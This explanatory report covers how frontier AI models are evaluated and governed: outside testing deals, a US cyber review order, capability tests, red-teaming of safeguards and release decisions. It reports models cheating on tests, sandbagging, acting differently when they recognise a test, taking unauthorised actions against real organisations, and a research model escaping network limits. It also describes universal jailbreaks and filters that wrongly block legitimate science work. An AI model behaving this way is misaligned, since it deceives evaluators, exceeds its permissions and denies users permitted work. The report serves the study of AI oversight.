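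The terms do protect Transluce's independence in some ways. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. It will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will know roughly where the gaps in the evidence are. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

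Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for the findings. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

### The executive order's voluntary route

The June 2026 executive order creates a separate arrangement, led by the Treasury and the security agencies, that covers only hacking ability. Section 3 gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

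A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that description. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A local utility, for example, might use the model to find and repair flaws in its software before criminals have the same tool.

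The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. They are also a maximum, so if a developer plans to supply its partners on 1 March, giving the government access from either 30 January or 22 February would fit the wording. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models.

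The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official who said the framework was complete and talks on the next steps were under way. The White House did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials previewed it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then called for its publication, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest companies. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments, a question that matters to Britain's AISI.

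### Is it licensing in practice?

The government was already influencing releases before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and said it had limited the launch at the government's request. It had told the government about the partners' participation. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open one. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad release.

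The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such episodes amount to licensing without a law. OpenAI made its announcement two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. In the article's view, a company that has just seen this happen to a rival will treat a request as an order. The article accepts that no single step creates a licensing regime and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main objection is to the secrecy, which could let a president approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's without giving a reason. It recommends that Congress require disclosure of any restriction and allow the courts to review it.

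The article comes from a think tank strongly critical of Trump, and its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the list of open questions, so the two pieces are not independent support for the argument. The administration's reply is in section 3(c) and in its description of the tests as voluntary. The order's text supports this reply, since it contains no penalty for a developer that declines. Nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

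The GPT-5.6 release nevertheless resembled licensing in one important way, because OpenAI waited for the government before selling the model widely. But it lacked the protections that usually come with a licence. An applicant for a building permit can read the building code, learn why the city rejected the plans, and appeal. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and because the framework is secret, later developers are in much the same position.

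The Congressional Research Service sees the opposite danger, that a voluntary system will be too weak. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Both criticisms can be correct, because a company that fears retaliation may comply with requests that have no legal basis while others can stay away.

The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. To fix this, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving the technical assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies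 would still make the final decision, much as they do when they authorise cloud services for federal use. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

An extra assessor would take time out of a window of at most 30 days. The research centres also work for the defence and security agencies whose judgment they would be checking, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. But a second technical opinion could catch errors in the benchmark, and published criteria would make it harder to give early access as a political favour.

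### What a test before release can miss

Thirty days is a short time to study a frontier model. Transluce has six weeks to review only part of OpenAI's testing and plans a more complete assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research has four months. A government team with a fixed set of hacking tests may need less time than either, but thirty days leaves it little time to investigate a surprising result.

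The model can also change during the test. If post-training continues, testers who receive an early version may examine something different from what customers get. If they wait for the final version, they have less time, and the company has already planned its launch, so it has more to lose from a delay. One remedy is to start with an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final version. The order does not require developers to send a changed model back to the government, though the unpublished framework might.

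All these voluntary arrangements depend on the developer's goodwill, which is least reliable when a company expects a bad result. The June order relies on developers to take part, and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Public reports of refusals make it more embarrassing for a company to say no, but they cannot force it to give access.

The largest gap in outside testing is internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside testers have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. By then the company's own staff may have used the model for months. During that time, a model with unintended aims could run copies of itself without permission or interfere with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such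 as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which tests of the model alone cannot show. Apollo argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The executive order does not close this gap, because its window for government access ends when the model is released to trusted partners. A developer can keep a model for its own research without ever releasing it to them. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but it gives the state only summaries of the developer's own risk assessments and no access to the model.

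A regulator could inspect whatever models a company is using on a given date, rather than tying inspection to a release. In an early 2026 pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March, a period that did not depend on any company's launch. The pilot was voluntary, but it shows that four competing developers could give the same outside evaluator access to their internal models in the same month.

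As part of the assessments at OpenAI, Transluce will also have access to at least one model that the company uses only internally. Its results on that model will go to the Foundation board's safety committee, not to the public. The announced terms do not mention sending them to a regulator.

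## Measuring dangerous capabilities

Evaluators start from a particular harm because no test detects danger in general. They work out what someone would have to do to cause the harm, then test how much of that the model can do or help with.

### From a threat to a score

Most evaluators of frontier models concentrate on four threats: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and AI that automates AI research. They break each threat into steps. Someone making a biological weapon would need materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the agent. In a cyberattack, the intruder gets into a network, takes over an account, uses it to reach better-protected machines, and steals or destroys something. To escape control, a model would have to get past its monitors and keep running on computers its developer does not manage. To automate research, it would have to choose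 experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results.

Tests for loss of control need to measure what a model tends to do, called its propensity, as well as what it can do, because a model that could evade its monitors might never try. Testers measure propensity by giving the model an opportunity to misbehave without asking it to.

The evaluator then chooses tasks to represent the steps, often using substitutes. No responsible laboratory would ask a beginner to make a dangerous virus, so researchers use a harmless one that requires similar techniques. If the substitute is much easier or harder than the real step, the result will be misleading even if the scoring is careful.

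The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. Testers remove refusals where the developer allows it, supply tools, try different instructions and give the model time to work. The token limit alone can change the result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

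Finally, the evaluator scores the attempts and compares them with a threshold. A company that sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that its model passes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

OpenAI has a threshold for hacking, which it calls Critical. A model meets this threshold if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. A model also meets it by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. No single score corresponds to that definition, and words such as "many" leave room for judgment. After preliminary tests of its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out that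 Astra had reached the Critical level. Similarly, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests on biology could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

### What each kind of test costs and can prove

| Method | Main cost | What a strong result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Experts to write the questions; running them is cheap | The model knows the material | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
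| Agent task | Experts to build each task, and computing | The model can complete one step alone | Whether it can link many steps |
| Simulated network | Specialists to build the network, and long runs | The model can complete a whole attack on that network | How it would fare against real defenders |
| Expert judgement | Experts' time | An informed estimate where no good test exists | How far the experts are wrong |
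| Controlled trial | Months of work and many paid participants | Access to the model changes what people achieve | Newer models and different users |

Question sets are the easiest tests to repeat for every new model, but they can exaggerate how much a model would help a novice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models outperform experts on tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Experts write those questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

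Agent tasks require the model to act. AISI has 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert level of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

AISI also converts such results into a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes under the 2.5-million-token limit. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A time horizon is easier to understand than a pass rate, but AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

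Experts can also misjudge which tasks will be hard for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluator's tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%, so its success rate rose slightly as the rated difficulty increased. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so the tests can still measure improvement in later models.

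Few governments can measure dangerous capabilities themselves. Most of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to learn whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory is to give it to some of them and not to others. Hong and colleagues did this between June and August 2025, in the largest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

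The study gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Apart from safety training, the staff gave no laboratory instruction, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

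The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from its known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the middle three tasks as the main outcome.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), and neither was the difference on any single task.

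Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 stages across the trial, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the stage was larger in the AI group.

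Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a further analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering the chance of success by about a quarter, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it. They expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear, which is a reason not to rely on expert judgement alone.

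Participants' records suggest the benefit was small partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Forty percent of the AI group also never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

For later models, the trial is mainly a reason not to read too much into written tests. Mid-2025 models already scored very well on them, so a higher score for a late-2026 model does not prove that it would help a beginner in the lab. But the trial does not show that the newer model is safe either. Better models may remove some of the obstacles, such as wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology tools that already make fewer such errors. Users are also becoming more skilled with AI. Keeping cells free of contamination depends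 more on practice, so text may help less there.

Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and the trial did not include trained biologists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

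A trial like this is too slow to decide whether an individual model should be released. Participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, OpenAI released GPT-5 while they were still working, and the results came out the following February. A government with 30 days to examine a model has to use quicker tests, but an occasional trial can show how far those tests overstate or understate the help people actually get.

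### A government test of a simulated company

Hacking is easier to test because the model can do the whole job on a computer. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In its two earlier ranges, experts had arranged weaknesses into a chain for the model to find. AISI reported that in spring 2026 a version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both, solving "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

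AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gave results from its hardest cyber range yet, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, and software on the machines watches for attacks. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security.

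Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection, but no login. AISI told it only to recover a scrambled form of the password that controls the research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title was not typical, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

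The comparison between models is strong evidence of a real advance, because all three faced the same network. The results are much weaker evidence of what the models could do to a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. No human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. A mistake in the router's settings let the models skip part of the intended attack by reaching protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

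Other limits may have led the test to understate what the models can do. AISI expects that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. Zero Energy resembles one part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, since the models received only a goal and had to devise the attack themselves. But a test on a single small network without defenders is too little evidence to show that a model meets the definition.

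### How much a run of failures proves

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 20 times out of 20. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing only failures in n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 20 attempts,

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

A model with a 14% chance of succeeding on each attempt will still fail all 20 attempts in about 5% of tests. For tests with more attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the success rate at which a model would fail every attempt in 5% of tests.

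Tests are more likely to miss rarer abilities. If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row. Over 1,000 attempts, it would succeed about 10 times.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest true rate still plausible (95% bound) | Chance of missing a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Less than 0.01% |

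A 1% success rate matters more when the user loses little by failing. A criminal who uses a model to attack thousands of company networks may need only one success, but someone who loses weeks of laboratory work and scarce materials with each failed attempt cannot rely on such odds.

Ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 attempts. At $168 a run, that would cost around $50,000 on the Zero Energy network, which a government can afford for a few important tests. The results would not show much about other networks, though, because every attempt would be affected by the peculiarities of this one. Testers learn more about a model's general ability by spreading the attempts over many different tasks.

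Small samples make successes hard to interpret too. GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, half as often as Mythos Preview. The 95% ranges for their true success rates are roughly 7 to 65% and 26 to 88%, so these runs alone cannot show which model is better. GPT-6.2 Astra's result on Zero Energy is more informative. It succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its true rate at 78% or more with 95% confidence. Some official assessments include such ranges, among them NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model.

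A small test can also miss misbehaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking challenge that it ran 122 times in 2026 with several models, all with internet access. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. At that average rate, there is about an 18% chance that a test of 20 runs would include no such action.

There was also a large difference between models within the average. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that its Mythos 5 accounted for nine cases in 43 runs, which leaves one case in the other 79 runs. At a rate of one in 79, a 20-run test would miss the behaviour about 78% of the time. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it resumed most of its evaluations about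 two months later, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

### Scores that are too low or too high

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and repeating the test with the same weakness does not correct the error. The usual sign is a score that keeps rising as testers allow more computing. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks. Scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, and the researchers saw no plateau. A score from the steep part of such a curve is only a minimum estimate of the model's capability. Evaluators can test at several budgets and publish the whole curve, and they can repeat the test when the developer supplies a newer version. AISI revised its estimate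 of Mythos Preview upwards after receiving a newer version.

A saturated test is one that the best models nearly always pass, so it can no longer measure how much better they are. AISI found that, without its token limit, models succeeded so often on its narrow tasks that it could not calculate a time horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do. Zero Energy now has a similar problem with the GPT-6 models. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). AISI has so far responded by building harder ranges, and has said it will add active defences.

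If a model saw the questions or answers during training, its score will be too high. One check is to write a new version of the test from material that appeared after the model's training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39%. The first score was a poor guide to how Astra would handle new flaws, but the gap does not prove that it had memorised the old answers, because the new flaws may be harder.

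Models can also find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses a model that recognised a benchmark and retrieved its answer key, so its score partly measured skill at exploiting the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried prohibited actions or shortcuts. Such cheating may not show in the final score, but testers can find it by reading the record of what the model did. They can also keep answers private and restrict internet access. A prohibited shortcut may still deserve attention in a hacking test, because finding a way round the rules is part of the skill being tested.

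### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only when tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 12 models could tell the two apart in 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and given one record of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within each company's family of models, the newest scored highest.

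These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The scores also do not establish that a model acts on what it notices. On that point, *The Evaluation Differential* describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Good behaviour in a test that a model can recognise is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how easily models can recognise it.

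The worry in a capability test is that a model will sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), AISI researchers and colleagues studied how well testers could detect this. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

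In 160 hours, the testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They read the models' answers, tried different prompts and used probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three honest ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and the ability to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

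Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single worked example from the test restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes improved the other models as well, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This limitation may not matter much to a regulator, because the decision depends on what the model can do.

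A simpler check for deliberate underperformance is to look for scores well below chance. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will get 10 or fewer less than once in 1,000 tries. A score that low suggests that the model knows the answers and is avoiding them. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer, which this check would miss. Probes are not yet a dependable alternative. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that their accuracy varies between models and that they work poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

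Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers briefly train a model on examples of the test before trusting a low score. They caution that their own models were directly trained to underperform, and that a model that underperforms strategically without such training might resist this method. Outside testers can use the method only if the developer lets them train the model.

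## Red-teaming the safeguards and deciding on release

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls Astra the first model the company has placed at that level. OpenAI required stronger safeguards rather than shelving the model, and the public now uses it.

Besides what a model can do, the risk from releasing it depends on how many people try to misuse it and how often the safeguards stop them:

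expected harm = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × chance that the help leads to harm × size of the harm

Nobody has reliable numbers for every term, but a capable model with strong safeguards can be safer to release than a weaker one with none. This reasoning works only while the developer keeps the weights private, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

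Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it sells one underlying model in two forms, as described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. The case for letting the public use Fable therefore rests on its safeguards. Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to try to break them.

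### A red-team exercise

Testers first decide what kind of attacker to imitate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places a model in its middle tier for biological risk if it could help a novice create a known threat, and in the top tier if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Testers might imitate a beginner with an ordinary account for the middle tier, but for the top tier they should imitate a well-funded group with many accounts and months to work.

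They then decide how many people will be on the team, how many hours they will work, and how much they will know about the filters. Nobody can interpret the result without these details, because failing to get past the filters in 20 hours is much weaker evidence that they work than failing in 3,000.

The team also has to decide what counts as breaking the safeguards before it starts testing. A single forbidden answer rarely helps an attacker much, because a serious project needs correct answers to many questions. Testers therefore look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most of a fixed list of forbidden questions. They compare the answers with those of a model without safeguards, since vague or wrong answers are little help to an attacker.

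When the team finds a way past the safeguards, the developer retrains the filter, closes accounts or restricts access. It then tests again with variants of the attack and, ideally, new testers. It should also rerun a sample of harmless requests, because the easiest way to stop an attack is to block many harmless requests along with it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested and revised a filter. First, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for flaws they find. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and 4.4% with it. The new filter refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic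 and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic then opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Government testers have also found that safeguards are improving but can still be broken. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For biological misuse, the time its experts needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Seven hours is still only a working day, and an attacker who finds a method can share it. Safeguards also differ greatly between developers. In September 2025 CAISI reported that the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking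 technique, compared with 8% for American reference models.

All these figures are from 2025, and both attackers and filters have improved since. OpenAI now also uses models as attackers. According to a Japanese news report, Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI sets out three stages of safety measures for AI in development* (2026), groups of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to reach the internet from inside its research systems.

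Detecting a failure and stopping it need separate tests, as a real incident at OpenAI showed in September. A research model in training found a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It also has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

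### What a 99.5% filter lets through

Suppose a filter stops 99.5% of harmful attempts and blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. If the model receives 10,000 harmful attempts and 100 million harmless requests, the filter lets 50 harmful attempts through and blocks 100,000 harmless requests.

Only about one in eleven blocked requests is harmful, because harmless users far outnumber harmful ones. A company that punished everyone the filter caught would mostly punish innocent people. Checking each blocked request by hand would take more than 1,800 hours, at a minute per request.

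The developer can make the filter stricter or looser. The first and last rows below use invented rates to show how the two kinds of error trade off:

| Filter | Harmful attempts let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 99.9%, with 1% false alarms | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Stops 99.5%, with 0.1% false alarms | 50 | 100,000 |
| Stops 99%, with 0.015% false alarms | 100 | 15,000 |

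Anthropic faced this choice in 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes filters on Fable 5 that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building advanced AI. Anthropic warned that the filters were imperfect and could interfere with legitimate work. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) gives an example. Patro, who maintains a widely used program for analysing gene activity, asked Fable to help rewrite it in another programming language. The filter immediately rejected the request and offered a less capable model.

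*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. A cut of that size would reduce the wrongly blocked requests in the example from 100,000 to 15,000. Whether it is worth making depends on how many more harmful attempts get through, so a developer that announces the drop in blocks should also publish that number.

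The 50 attempts that get through are also not 50 disasters. Some will yield useless answers and some will come from people who could never act on them. The larger worry is one person who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

If a filter blocks 99.5% of harmful requests on average and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 39% chance of getting through at least once. Closing the account after ten attempts reduces that chance to 5%, provided the attacker can't open another. Attempts are not independent for someone with a universal jailbreak, who gets through nearly every time. The filter's average is almost no guide to the risk from that person, so developers need human red-teamers as well as large automated tests.

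### From test results to a signature

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities trigger which protections. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by METR, found that 12 company policies included deployment protections but only nine set capability thresholds.

OpenAI staff run tests with score levels fixed in advance. If a model reaches one, they look for further evidence, such as expert red-teaming. When the evidence has left doubt, OpenAI has sometimes treated the threshold as crossed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

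The next step is to assess residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The group judges whether the model is safe enough to deploy and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI's governance framework forbids deployment until further measures reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

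With Astra, this process changed how OpenAI worked before any release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for deployment and put its largest planned run on hold. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

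OpenAI was also rewriting the framework it was applying, and there were doubts about whether the team behind it still existed. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, says the model had probably crossed it. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy such a weapon.

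In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Its evidence, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), came partly from an exercise in which people worked with the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. In the first scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days. Their equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

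Those results suggest a large benefit, but the graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For instance, the model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. It could assist with research quickly but could not tell good ideas from poor ones, whereas CB-2 requires the judgment of a rare specialist.

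Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. The graders' estimate nearly doubled from one model to the next, and a reader cannot tell whether 30 days would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance, because each model looks a little better than the last until somebody finds a way around the weaknesses that had kept the earlier ones safe.

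That doubt is reasonable, because the verdict depends on a weakness in judgment that better tools or a more skilled team might correct after release. Anthropic could answer part of the criticism by stating before the next exercise which feasibility score would count as crossing CB-2. Since February 2026, however, its policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, which lets the company consider more evidence but makes its decisions harder to predict.

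### Safety cases and staged reviews

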